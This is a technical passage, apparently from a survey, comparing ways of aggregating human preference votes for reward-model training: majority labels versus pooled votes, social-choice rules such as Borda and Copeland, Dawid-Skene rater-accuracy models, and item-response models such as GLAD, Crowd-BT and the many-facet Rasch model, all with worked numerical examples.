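Instead of taking a majority to deal with errors, a developer can keep every vote and let the errors average out over many comparisons during training. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) compare the two approaches mathematically in *How many labelers do you have?*

Cheng and colleagues study classification in general. In their basic model, each item has a list of numerical features x, and all raters use the same weights θ to turn these into a score, θ·x. Each rater then votes independently, and the probability of a "yes" is the logistic function of the score. A Bradley-Terry reward model has the same form if developers train only its final linear layer. In that case, x is the difference between two answers' features, and θ·x is the difference between their scores.

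The direction of the weights determines which answer scores higher, and their length determines how large the score differences are. Cheng and colleagues define classification error as the distance between the estimated and true directions. Their calibration error compares the full weights, so it also includes errors in length. Doubling all the weights leaves every ranking unchanged but turns a predicted probability of 70% into 84%.

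The table summarises their results for m raters per item when the number of items is large and the features follow a normal distribution.

| | All votes | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction, rater model correct | Falls as 1/m | Falls as 1/√m |
| Variance of the direction, rater model wrong | Stops falling as m grows | Falls as 1/√m |
| Length of the weights, rater model correct | Correct | Too long by a factor that grows as √m |

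When the rater model is correct, keeping all the votes is better for both the direction and the length of the learned reward. Going from one rater to nine cuts the variance of the direction to a ninth with all votes, but only to roughly a third with majority labels. Majority labels also make the length grow, which is the same inflation as in the first table.

Majority labels are less efficient because, for pairs that aren't close, they show which response most people prefer but not by how much. With a hundred raters, a pair gets the label A almost every time whether 65% or 95% of people prefer A. With m raters, labels vary much only for pairs within about 1/√m of an even split, which make up about 1/√m of the data.

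The size of the disadvantage therefore depends on how many pairs are nearly tied. If most are, majority labels do almost as well as all the votes. If very few are, adding raters can even make the estimate from majority labels less stable, because the labels become so consistent that a model can fit them perfectly with ever larger weights.

Cheng and colleagues prove that majority labels alone don't identify the length of the weights. To correct the inflation afterwards, a developer must also know how many raters voted and how their votes depend on the score. If every panel has three members and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the developer could replace the predicted probability q in the loss with 3q² − 2q³, the probability that the majority prefers A. This would remove the bias but wouldn't restore the lost information. Even with the right formula, the length becomes harder to estimate as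 the panels grow.

#### When the model of raters is wrong

Majority labels work better when raters don't follow the logistic curve that the reward model assumes. Suppose raters press the wrong button one time in ten, even when one answer is obviously better. The vote share for the better answer then levels off at 90%, while the logistic curve continues towards 100%. A model trained on all the votes has to fit this plateau with a curve of the wrong shape, and adding raters only makes the mismatch clearer. With many raters, the majority almost always picks the better answer despite these slips.

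Cheng and colleagues show that this advantage holds for a wide range of curves, including when each rater has a different one. They see it as a reason to clean data when developers can't model the raters well. They also show that developers who can estimate each rater's reliability may recover the faster 1/m rate by using all the votes.

But their result covers only some ways in which a model can be wrong. All raters must still share the same weights, and each must be more likely than not to vote for the higher-scoring answer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that majority labels are robust when subgroups have opposite preferences or when a comparison misleads most raters.

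#### Experiments with images

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on two sets of images with real human labels. The first has 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each labelled by 39 online workers. They used a neural network to extract features from the images, reduced these to 25 numbers per image, and trained simple classifiers with labels from 1 to 35 workers per image. They repeated the experiment 100 times and tested each classifier on images it hadn't seen. Using more workers reduced classification error whether the classifier was trained on majority votes or on all votes, but training on all votes gave lower classification and calibration errors.

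The second set, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 images of animals and vehicles with about 50 labels each. On the full set the two methods performed almost equally, because people were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Cheng and colleagues then selected 441 images on which at most 90% of people agreed. On these, keeping all votes again gave lower errors of both kinds.

The contrast between the full set and the hard images supports their explanation, since the choice of label shouldn't matter when everyone agrees. Preference data are probably more like the hard images, because raters often disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The calibration result is less surprising than the classification result. The calibration test compares predictions with vote shares, and only one of the classifiers was trained to match those.

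The bird experiment also has only about 97 training images for its 25 features, so the majority labels may have been easy to fit perfectly. That would make the weights unstable and put majority voting at a particular disadvantage. Large reward models can also fit many of their training labels, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas don't apply when a model can separate the labels perfectly. Their results are a good guide to the direction of the effect in reward models but not to its size, which only experiments with language models can measure.

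### Three answers to the same prompt

With two answers to a prompt, majority labels and individual votes produce the same winner if there are enough raters. With three or more answers, the winners can differ. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled votes ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that people prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. In the example it is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B, although 60% do.

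If developers replace each vote share with the majority's choice before training, the order changes. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

Majority labels therefore meet two requirements that pooled votes can violate. Majority consistency requires that an answer comes first overall if more than half of the voters rank it first. Condorcet consistency requires that an answer comes first overall if it beats every other answer in a one-on-one majority vote. A meets both conditions, but pooled votes rank B above it.

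This is the strongest argument for majority voting when people have different preferences and no answer is objectively correct. In the example, pooled votes put B ahead of A, but they would have put A ahead if the developer had never collected comparisons with C, which nobody ranks first. With majority labels, A wins whether or not C is in the dataset. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the other answers' scores under pooled votes, a related weakness described in the survey by Halpern and colleagues. Since developers usually generate the candidate answers with a language model, the mix of answers can be fairly arbitrary.

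#### Panels are smaller than populations

The guarantee applies to the majorities in the data, which may differ from those in the population. If a different panel of three raters judges each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 42% of the time (0.648²), or 47% with panels of five. Xiao and colleagues extend their result to datasets with a single rater per comparison and suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. But with one rater per pair, A wins both comparisons only 36% of the time, so the answer that wins in the data often isn't the one most people prefer.

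Training on many similar prompts doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the same division of opinion occurs across thousands of prompts, and the reward model learns the average label for each kind of comparison. With panels of three, A beats each of the other answers 64.8% of the time, so its average is also 64.8%. B's average is 67.6%, so B still ranks first. With panels of five, A ranks first, with 68.3% to B's 65.9%. In this example, a panel of three is too small for majority voting to rank A first, which is the result that makes the method attractive.

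Both theorems also assume that the reward model can give each answer any score. Real reward models use the same parameters for all answers. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where this leads a model to rank two answers in the wrong order, even though every rater agrees on which is better.

#### Whether the majority's favourite should win

A developer may also prefer B because nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent of people rank A last. Borda counts tend to favour widely acceptable answers like B over divisive ones like A. Critics of the rule object that this can reward bland answers over distinctive ones.

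If three voters prefer one answer and two prefer another, Xiao and colleagues suggest that a language model could give the answers 60% and 40% of the time, because always giving the first would ignore the other two voters. A Bradley-Terry model trained on enough individual votes can produce these proportions if the language model chooses each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With majority labels from panels of five, the proportions would be 68% and 32%, and with very large panels the second answer would almost disappear.

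Neither pooled votes nor majority labels account for how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whom come from high-income families. The majority would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, while the low-income minority needs the information badly. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing it and 20% gain ten. Including it gives an average gain of 1.2 units per user, but both methods favour leaving it out.

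Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. Training on majority labels can still make the outcome worse for the minority than training on individual votes does. If the language model starts by including the information half the time and β is 1, training on individual votes reduces this to 20%, and training on majorities of five reduces it to 6%.

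## How do latent-class models weigh raters by estimated accuracy?

Majority voting counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. A developer who knew how often each rater is right could give the careful one more weight. Developers rarely have correct answers to check raters against, but they can use agreement between raters as evidence of accuracy. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rate from this evidence. Their example was patient records, in which observers make errors and the patient's true response may be unavailable.

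In the Dawid-Skene model, the unobserved true label is A for a proportion π of comparisons and B for the rest. Each rater j has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater casts each vote for each true label. With two possible votes, it contains two free numbers:

a_j = P(rater j votes A, given that the true label is A)

b_j = P(rater j votes B, given that the true label is B)

A and B are often just the first and second answers on the screen, so a large difference between a_j and b_j can mean that the rater favours one position.

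The model also assumes that votes are independent given the true label. If A is truly better, one rater's mistaken vote for B doesn't change the probability that another rater also votes for B. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this as the model's key assumption.

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) explains that Dawid-Skene has exactly one class for each possible label, so its error rates measure how well raters recognise each label. Other latent-class models can have any number of classes.

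### From accuracy to weights

Suppose first that the developer knows the error rates. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the true label is A:

P(A | votes) / P(B | votes) = π / (1 − π) × the product over raters of P(vote | A) / P(vote | B)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, therefore describe the model as a weighted voting rule. If rater j has the same accuracy p_j for both labels, the weight of the rater's vote is

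w_j = ln(p_j / (1 − p_j))

The weight is 2.20 for a rater with 90% accuracy, 0.41 for one with 60%, and 0 for one who guesses. A rater with 20% accuracy has a weight of −1.39, so that rater's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

Suppose A and B are equally common as true labels. A rater with 90% accuracy votes for A, and two raters with 60% accuracy vote for B. The odds in favour of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the posterior probability that A is the true label, given the votes, is 0.80. A majority vote would choose B. With the 90% rater still voting for A, it would take six raters with 60% accuracy voting for B to make B more probable than A.

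This panel's majority label is right 79.2% of the time, less often than its best member. The weighted vote always matches the best rater's label, so it is right 90% of the time.

Smaller differences in accuracy often don't change the label. If two raters are right 70% of the time, a third must be right more than 84.5% of the time to overrule them. For a panel with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the weighted vote therefore always matches the majority. It also matches the majority when all raters are equally accurate and neither true label is more common. Under those conditions, a 2–2 split leaves each label with a probability of 50%.

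With a confusion matrix, the model also gives zero weight to votes from raters who always pick the first answer, because those votes are equally likely whichever answer is better. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) points out that these raters do no harm in a Dawid-Skene model, whereas a majority vote counts them in full.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

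Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each rater is equally accurate on both labels, the probability that raters j and k agree is

agreement = p_j p_k + (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k)

It helps to write g_j = 2p_j − 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. The formula then becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = g_j × g_k

In the panel above, g is 0.8 for the best rater and 0.2 for the others. The best rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. Three agreement rates are enough to recover three accuracies. For the best rater, g² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64, so g is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%.

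Estimating these rates well takes a lot of data. With 100 shared comparisons, an agreement rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Reliably distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 2,500 shared comparisons.

Real datasets have many raters, who judge different comparisons and may be better at one label than the other. Dawid and Skene estimate everything together with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the raters. Let T_i be the current probability that comparison i has the true label A. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, recommend starting from the majority vote, so T_i is 1 if the majority chose A and 0 if it chose B. The M-step then updates the class frequency and the error rates:

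π = the average of T_i over all comparisons

a_j = (sum of T_i where rater j voted A) / (sum of T_i over everything j judged)

b_j = (sum of 1 − T_i where rater j voted B) / (sum of 1 − T_i over everything j judged)

A comparison with T_i = 0.8 counts as 0.8 of an A comparison and 0.2 of a B comparison. The E-step uses the new error rates to update the labels:

T_i = π × P(votes | A) / [π × P(votes | A) + (1 − π) × P(votes | B)]

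Here P(votes | A) is the product of the individual raters' probabilities. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

In the example, the first M-step measures how often each rater agrees with the majority, which is 82% for the best rater and 76% for the other two. This overrates the weaker raters, because each one's vote counts towards the majority it is compared with. At these values, two weak raters still outvote the best one. With unlimited data, the estimates reach 77% and 64% in the sixth round, and the best rater's vote then narrowly outweighs the other two. Further rounds move the estimates towards the true values of 90% and 60%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". Sinha and colleagues found that its labels for one dataset were still changing after 100 rounds.

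Simpler methods that score raters against a consensus can get stuck near the start of this process. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested one on simulated raters. With three votes per item, even raters who were deliberately wrong received almost full weight, and the method behaved like majority voting.

### Why three raters are the minimum

With k raters who all judge the same comparisons, the model has 2k + 1 unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the class frequency. There are 2^k possible vote patterns, and their frequencies must add up to 1, so the data provide 2^k − 1 independent frequencies.

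| Raters | Unknowns | Free frequencies | Left over for testing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | none (two too few) |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 | 20 |

With two raters, different error rates can produce exactly the same votes, and more comparisons don't help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proves that each item needs at least three votes even if all raters are assumed to have the same error rates.

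Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that two raters can be enough if the items are divided into two groups according to an existing model's predictions. This gives six free frequencies and adds only one unknown, because each group has its own class frequency. But the raters must have the same error rates in both groups. That might not hold if a developer divided comparisons by a reward model's scores, since pairs with a large score difference may also be easier for people.

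Three raters are just enough to estimate the model if each does better or worse than guessing. But the model's seven unknowns can usually match the seven observed frequencies exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the votes are independent. Only extreme data, such as those that imply an accuracy above 100%, would reveal a problem. With a fourth rater, there are six more frequencies than unknowns, which makes it possible to test the independence assumption.

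These counts are for a fixed panel, whereas in MultiPref only four of the 227 raters judged each comparison. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* warns that with many missing votes, it can be unclear whether the model is identifiable. The number of votes per comparison matters less for a rater's weight than how many votes the rater cast and how often other raters judged the same pairs. MultiPref raters cast about 176 votes each on average, far fewer than the 2,500 in the earlier calculation, but each rater's votes overlap with those of many others.

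### Label switching and raters with few votes

Even with unlimited data, one ambiguity remains, which statisticians call label switching. Swapping A and B in every true label, and changing the error rates to match, leaves the probability of the votes unchanged. Accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% therefore fit exactly as well as 10%, 40% and 40% with all the labels reversed.

A developer needs an assumption or some known answers to choose between the two solutions. Hanada and Futami assume that one designated rater is more likely to vote for a label when it is true. Paun and colleagues use a few items with known labels, such as five per class. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) handle the same symmetry in related models by choosing a suitable starting point, in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*. Starting from the majority vote favours the solution in which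 raters are mostly right, so to that extent Dawid-Skene still depends on the crowd being mostly right.

These models can give too much weight to a rater with few votes. If someone judges five comparisons and matches the estimated label each time, their estimated accuracy is 100% and their weight is infinite, so they would overrule any number of other raters.

A prior prevents this by adding imaginary earlier votes. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for understanding emotions, uses a Beta(10, 2) prior for each rater's reliability. In a Dawid-Skene model, this would be like starting every rater with ten correct votes and two errors. A rater who is right five times out of five would then have an estimated accuracy of 15/17, or 88%, while one who is right 450 times out of 500 would still have 90%.

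Priors can also encode trust in particular raters. *VGGSounder* (2025), an audio-visual benchmark, gave in-house experts without a voting history the equivalent of 50 imaginary votes. It also set the labels of some items to their known answers, which helps estimate the other raters' accuracy.

Another option is to learn the prior from the whole group of raters, which pulls the estimates for those with few votes towards the average. Paun and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy from 94% to 89% in a dataset from an online game, where a handful of skilled players cast most of the votes and many weaker players cast the rest. Accuracy fell because the players didn't form a single population.

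### A certain label can go with a weak preference

The posterior probability measures how probable it is under the model that a label is true. It doesn't measure how much better one answer is, or how many people prefer it. Suppose every rater is 80% accurate, so each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 4. A 3–2 vote and a 30–20 vote both give the majority answer 60% of the votes, but their posteriors differ. The 3–2 vote has a margin of one, which gives a posterior of 0.80. The 30–20 vote has a margin of ten, so the odds are 4^10, or about a million to one, and the posterior is almost 1.

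The 30–20 vote should also cast doubt on the model. If fifty raters were each 80% accurate and voted independently, the better answer would get more than 30 votes in over 99.9% of comparisons. A simpler explanation is that the answers are close in quality or that raters have different tastes. Dawid-Skene allows for neither, because it holds each rater's error rates fixed across comparisons.

This matters when developers use the posterior as a soft label. Suppose 70% of people prefer A on a certain kind of comparison, and the model estimates that all raters are 80% accurate. The posterior for A then averages 72.9% with panels of three and 79.6% with panels of five, which correspond to score differences of 0.99 and 1.36. Individual votes give a difference of 0.85, while majority labels give 1.29 with panels of three and 1.64 with panels of five. The posterior therefore inflates the score difference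 less than majority labels do, but the inflation still grows with panel size.

### What happens when errors are correlated

Difficult comparisons violate the independence assumption. In the earlier example, a fifth of the comparisons misled most raters, and each rater was right 78% of the time overall. Two such raters agree 77.2% of the time. Dawid-Skene treats all this agreement as evidence of accuracy and, with three raters, estimates that each is 87% accurate.

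The model is then far too confident. It gives a unanimous label a 99.7% chance of being right, when the real figure is 89.5%, and a 2–1 label 87% instead of 68%. Because the model fits the three-rater data perfectly, checking its fit to the votes won't reveal the error. Its labels are also no better than those from majority voting, because it gives equally accurate raters equal weights. Item-response models address the overconfidence by letting accuracy vary with the comparison.

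Correlation between particular raters can also reverse their ranking. Return to the panel with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, but suppose that the two weaker raters often fall for the same misleading answers and therefore agree 70% of the time instead of 52%. The agreement formula now gives

g² for the best rater = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.40 = 0.064

The model therefore estimates that the best rater is 63% accurate and the other two are 82% accurate. When the two weaker raters outvote the best one, the model assigns a 92% probability to their answer, but the best rater is right in 83% of these cases.

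Dawid-Skene can treat a rater from a minority subgroup as inaccurate, because a shared taste would have the same effect as shared errors. *RE-PO* (2025) presents a method that learns raters' reliability while training a language model. The method gives low weights to a group of MultiPref raters, whom the paper describes as noisy. The low weights show that these raters' choices often differ from the model's predictions, but not whether the raters were careless.

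How strongly people's errors correlate is uncertain. Kohli drew ten human labels for each item from pools of a hundred and found that the ten were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. That is much better than the AI judges, but the method captures only the correlation that comes from some items being harder than others, and misses any that comes from habits particular raters share.

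### Direct comparisons with majority voting

The study of retail products simulated votes by drawing each one independently, as the model assumes. Dawid-Skene labels were 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate than majority labels with three, five or seven votes per item. The gain fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when the simulation excluded raters who were deliberately wrong.

Gains on real data are less consistent. Paun and colleagues used four older datasets of language tasks with expert answers, while Kohli had nine AI models judge 1,000 items from each of four datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

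| Task | Source | Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word meanings | Paun and colleagues | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Whether one text implies another | Paun and colleagues | 10 | 90 | 92 |
| Order of events | Paun and colleagues | 10 | 94 | 94 |
| What a phrase refers to | Paun and colleagues | 7 (average) | 88 | 94 |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | Kohli | 9 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
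| Sentence pairs, SNLI | Kohli | 9 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| Explanations, AlphaNLI | Kohli | 9 | 88.7 | 89.5 |
| AI answers, RewardBench | Kohli | 9 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

The large gain came from the online game, where players differed greatly in skill and some gave almost the same answer every time. The 2-point gain on implied texts is about 16 of 800 items and isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On word meanings, nearly all the raters were more than 95% accurate, so weighting them could improve the results only slightly. Dawid-Skene also predicted held-out votes on this task less well than a model that gave every rater the same error rates, which suggests it had fitted chance patterns in the data.

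de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, cite Paun and colleagues, among others, as evidence that majority voting outperforms Dawid-Skene when a moderate number of fairly good raters vote. But majority voting doesn't beat Dawid-Skene on any of their four datasets. Kohli's MNLI result is better support. There, Dawid-Skene got 13 more items wrong than majority voting, which Kohli attributes to correlated errors that distort the estimated error rates.

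On seven datasets, Sinha and colleagues tested a faster version of Dawid-Skene that gives each item a definite label in every round. It beat majority voting on most of the datasets but did slightly worse on a set of 1,000 two-option questions with up to five votes each. They also found that fitting the votes better doesn't always produce more accurate labels.

*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reports that models with confusion matrices work well even with three or fewer labels per item, but that majority voting is still the most common method in practice. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a correct answer, so it supports Dawid-Skene more strongly when raters check facts than when they express taste. Developers have begun to use it for preferences. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, estimates confusion matrices from conflicting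 preference labels and assumes that a true preference exists.

#### Sixty pairs with four votes each

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, compared the two methods on a task closer to preference rating. Two co-authors and two research assistants read 60 pairs of statements about immigration and decided which statement in each pair expressed more fear, or called it a tie. Licht and colleagues deliberately made the task difficult by choosing pairs that two scoring methods had ranked in opposite orders. Krippendorff's alpha for the four raters was 0.413.

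| Result | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---:|---:|
| First statement | 21 | 29 |
| Second statement | 21 | 17 |
| Tie | 13 | 14 |
| No valid label | 5 | 0 |

Dawid-Skene and majority voting agreed with a kappa of 0.753 on the pairs where majority voting gave a valid label. Dawid-Skene also resolved the five remaining pairs, but the pairs have no known correct answers, so the study can't show which method was more accurate.

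The Dawid-Skene labels warrant some caution. With three possible votes, each rater's confusion matrix has six free numbers, so four raters and the class frequencies give 26 unknowns, estimated from only 60 pairs. On one pair, two raters called a tie and the other two split between the statements. Dawid-Skene selected the first statement, which had only one vote. The model's confidence was lower for this label than for any of the paper's other examples.

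The choice of method made little difference to the study's main question, whether people sided with scores from a language model or scores derived from earlier human comparisons. People favored the language model's scores 41 to 1 with majority labels and 35 to 1 with Dawid-Skene labels, although the published Dawid-Skene counts cover only 51 of the 60 pairs.

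## How do item-response models separate close comparisons from unreliable raters?

The Dawid-Skene model gives each rater fixed error rates, but even a careful rater will waver when two answers are nearly equal. Item-response models let a rater's accuracy depend on the comparison. They come from educational testing, where a wrong answer may mean that the student is weak or that the question is hard.

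The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The two-parameter logistic model adds the question's discrimination, a:

P(correct) = σ(a × (θ − b))

If a is large, students whose ability is slightly above the difficulty usually succeed, and those slightly below it usually fail. If a is near 0, ability hardly affects the result.

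For comparisons, the score difference d = r_A − r_B takes the place of θ − b, and the discrimination belongs to the rater. A second rater parameter, c_j, covers any bias that has nothing to do with content:

P(rater j votes for A) = σ(a_j × d + c_j)

A positive c_j means that the rater favours the first position. The model adds c_j when A appears first on the screen and subtracts it when A appears second, so developers have to vary the order and record it. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every rater has a discrimination of 1 and no bias.

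A rater with a discrimination of 2 picks the better answer 73% of the time when the score difference is 0.5, and so does a rater with a discrimination of 0.5 when the difference is 2. The same vote rate can therefore come from a reliable rater judging a close pair or an unreliable rater judging a clear one, and only votes on other comparisons can show which it is.

The model also handles large, divided panels better than Dawid-Skene does, because adding raters who split the same way makes the estimate more precise without making the preference look stronger. If all raters have a discrimination of 1, a 3–2 vote and a 30–20 vote both give an estimated difference of 0.41, which predicts 60% support. The standard error is 0.91 for the smaller panel and 0.29 for the larger one.

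### The same vote with different dissenters

Suppose that two raters prefer the short answer, A, in the necklace pair and one prefers B. From earlier votes, the developer knows that one rater has a discrimination of 2, that the other two have 0.5, and that nobody has a position bias. The most likely score difference satisfies

sum over raters of a_j × (y_j − σ(a_j × d)) = 0

where y_j is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. The table shows the solutions, with the case of equal raters for comparison.

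| Who voted for B | Estimated score difference | Chance that a rater with discrimination 1 picks A |
|---|---:|---:|
| One of three equal raters | 0.69 | 67% |
| A rater with discrimination 0.5 | 1.25 | 78% |
| The rater with discrimination 2 | −0.47 | 38% |

When the most reliable rater dissents, the estimate favours B even though A won the vote. That rater would rarely choose B if A were much better, whereas the other two often choose the worse answer. But with only three votes, the standard errors are large (1.6 for the second row and 1.0 for the third), so neither panel's votes establish which answer is better.

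### GLAD and Crowd-BT

An early model of this kind for crowdsourced labels was GLAD, from 2009. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, kept the assumption that every item has a true label but let accuracy vary with the item:

P(rater j gives item i its true label) = σ(α_j × β_i)

Here α_j is the rater's ability, and β_i, which is always positive, measures how easy the item is. For a comparison, this is the earlier formula without the position bias. The true label is the sign of the score difference, and β_i is the size of that difference.

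Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 50 simulated raters and 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Every rater was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. A bad rater is right 77% of the time overall, so Dawid-Skene gives that rater considerable weight even on hard images, where the rater's vote carries almost no information.

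The paper puts the ratio of good to bad raters at 25 to 1, but it was probably the reverse. With 48 good raters and two bad ones, the majority would almost never be wrong. With two good raters and 48 bad ones, it would be wrong on about 10% of images, which is close to the published figure. If the ratio was reversed, the simulation shows how GLAD performs with an unusually unreliable crowd.

The gain was similar on real data. Whitehill and colleagues asked online workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed enjoyment or were merely social. They report that GLAD matched expert labels on 78.1% of the photographs and majority voting on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs.

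Crowd-BT, from 2013, describes unreliable raters differently. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give its formula:

P(rater j votes for A) = η_j × σ(d) + (1 − η_j) × σ(−d)

A rater with η_j = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with η_j = 0.5 guesses at random, and one with η_j = 0 votes in reverse. Suppose a rater picks the better answer 62% of the time when the score difference is 1. That fits either a discrimination of 0.5 or an η of about 0.77. When the difference is 6, the first model predicts 95% and the second only 76%, so votes on very easy pairs show which model fits. Low discrimination describes a rater who has trouble detecting small differences, while an η below 1 describes one who keeps making mistakes however clear the comparison is.

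In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prefer a discrimination parameter for AI judges. They say these judges rarely vote perversely but vary in how well they detect small differences. People may have both faults, since anyone can press the wrong button on an obvious pair.

Modeling position bias involves a similar choice. For a rater with a discrimination of 1 and a position bias of 0.5, moving answer A from second to first place raises its chance of being chosen from 38% to 62% when the two answers are equally good, but only from 92% to 97% when A's quality is 3 units higher. Factor-BT, another model that Shejole and colleagues describe, assumes that raters sometimes ignore the content and follow features such as position. When they do, the order matters as much for clear pairs as for close ones.

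### Severity and graded votes

The many-facet Rasch model extends the Rasch model to graded ratings from several raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it to study how AI models rate the hatefulness of online comments:

ln [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = θ − δ − α_j − τ_k

θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ the difficulty of the survey question and α_j the rater's severity, meaning how much it takes for this rater to give a higher grade. τ_k is the threshold between two neighbouring grades.

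Severity cancels out of comparisons, just as the psychiatrists' differences in leniency do. The model has no discrimination parameter by design, because the Rasch tradition treats a rater who doesn't fit the model as a finding to investigate, not as a reason to make the model more flexible.

The same thresholds can bring preference strength into a comparison model:

ln [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = a_j × d + c_j − τ_k

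Suppose the grades run from "B much better" to "A much better" with no tie, and the three thresholds are −1, 0 and 1. A rater with a discrimination of 1 and no bias would then vote as follows.

| Score difference | B much better | B slightly better | A slightly better | A much better |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 13% | 37% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.85 | 3% | 18% | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 26% | 70% |

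Under these thresholds, two votes of "A much better" and one of "B slightly better" give a difference of 1.2. Two votes of "A slightly better" and one of "B much better" give −0.21, which puts B ahead even though most raters preferred A. A plain 2–1 count gives 0.69 in both cases.

These results depend on raters meaning the same thing by "much better". A rater who uses the extreme grades freely would have too much influence. Separate thresholds for each rater could correct this, but estimating them requires many votes per rater.

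The model also assumes that people choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers modest support, since people repeated their choice more often after saying "much better". The paper found the "slightly better" votes too inconsistent and left them out when testing models, whereas a threshold model can keep such votes and give them less influence. But if everyone consistently finds A slightly better, votes without grades are unanimous, and the model infers a large difference from a weak preference.

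Sachdeva and Boudol show that raters can agree well without using the grades as intended. They had nine AI models answer ten survey questions about each comment, using a scale that researchers had built from the ratings of 11,143 people. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, so some grades were never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment. Yet Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was 0.758, far higher than among the psychiatrists. In preference data, the same check would show whether "slightly better" works as a separate grade or should be merged with another.

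All nine AI models gave hateful grades more readily than the median human rater. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly stricter, and the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would move up a grade fell by a factor of 1.84. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and targeted group, the model was significantly more or less severe than its overall level predicted. Such differences don't cancel out in comparisons. A rater who is severe only towards long answers will vote for short ones, which looks like a preference for brevity in comparison data.

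### What the votes can determine

An item-response model can separate close comparisons from unreliable raters only if the raters overlap in what they judge. Suppose one person judges only code and another only poems, and the second votes less consistently. The poems may be closer in quality, or the second rater may be less reliable. The model can't distinguish these explanations, because doubling the score differences between poems and halving that rater's discrimination leaves every predicted vote unchanged.

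If two raters judge the same comparisons, the score differences are the same for both, so any difference in consistency must come from the raters. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for models without a position bias. The proof requires that the comparisons link all the answers, and that a chain of shared comparisons between answers with unequal scores links all the raters.

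Even then, two ambiguities remain, the first of which is scale. Doubling every discrimination and halving every score difference changes no prediction, so developers have to fix the unit. Xu and colleagues set the average logarithm of the discriminations to zero, while Shejole and colleagues fix the spread of the scores. The choice affects how strongly a given β pushes the language model towards high scores, but it doesn't affect the ranking.

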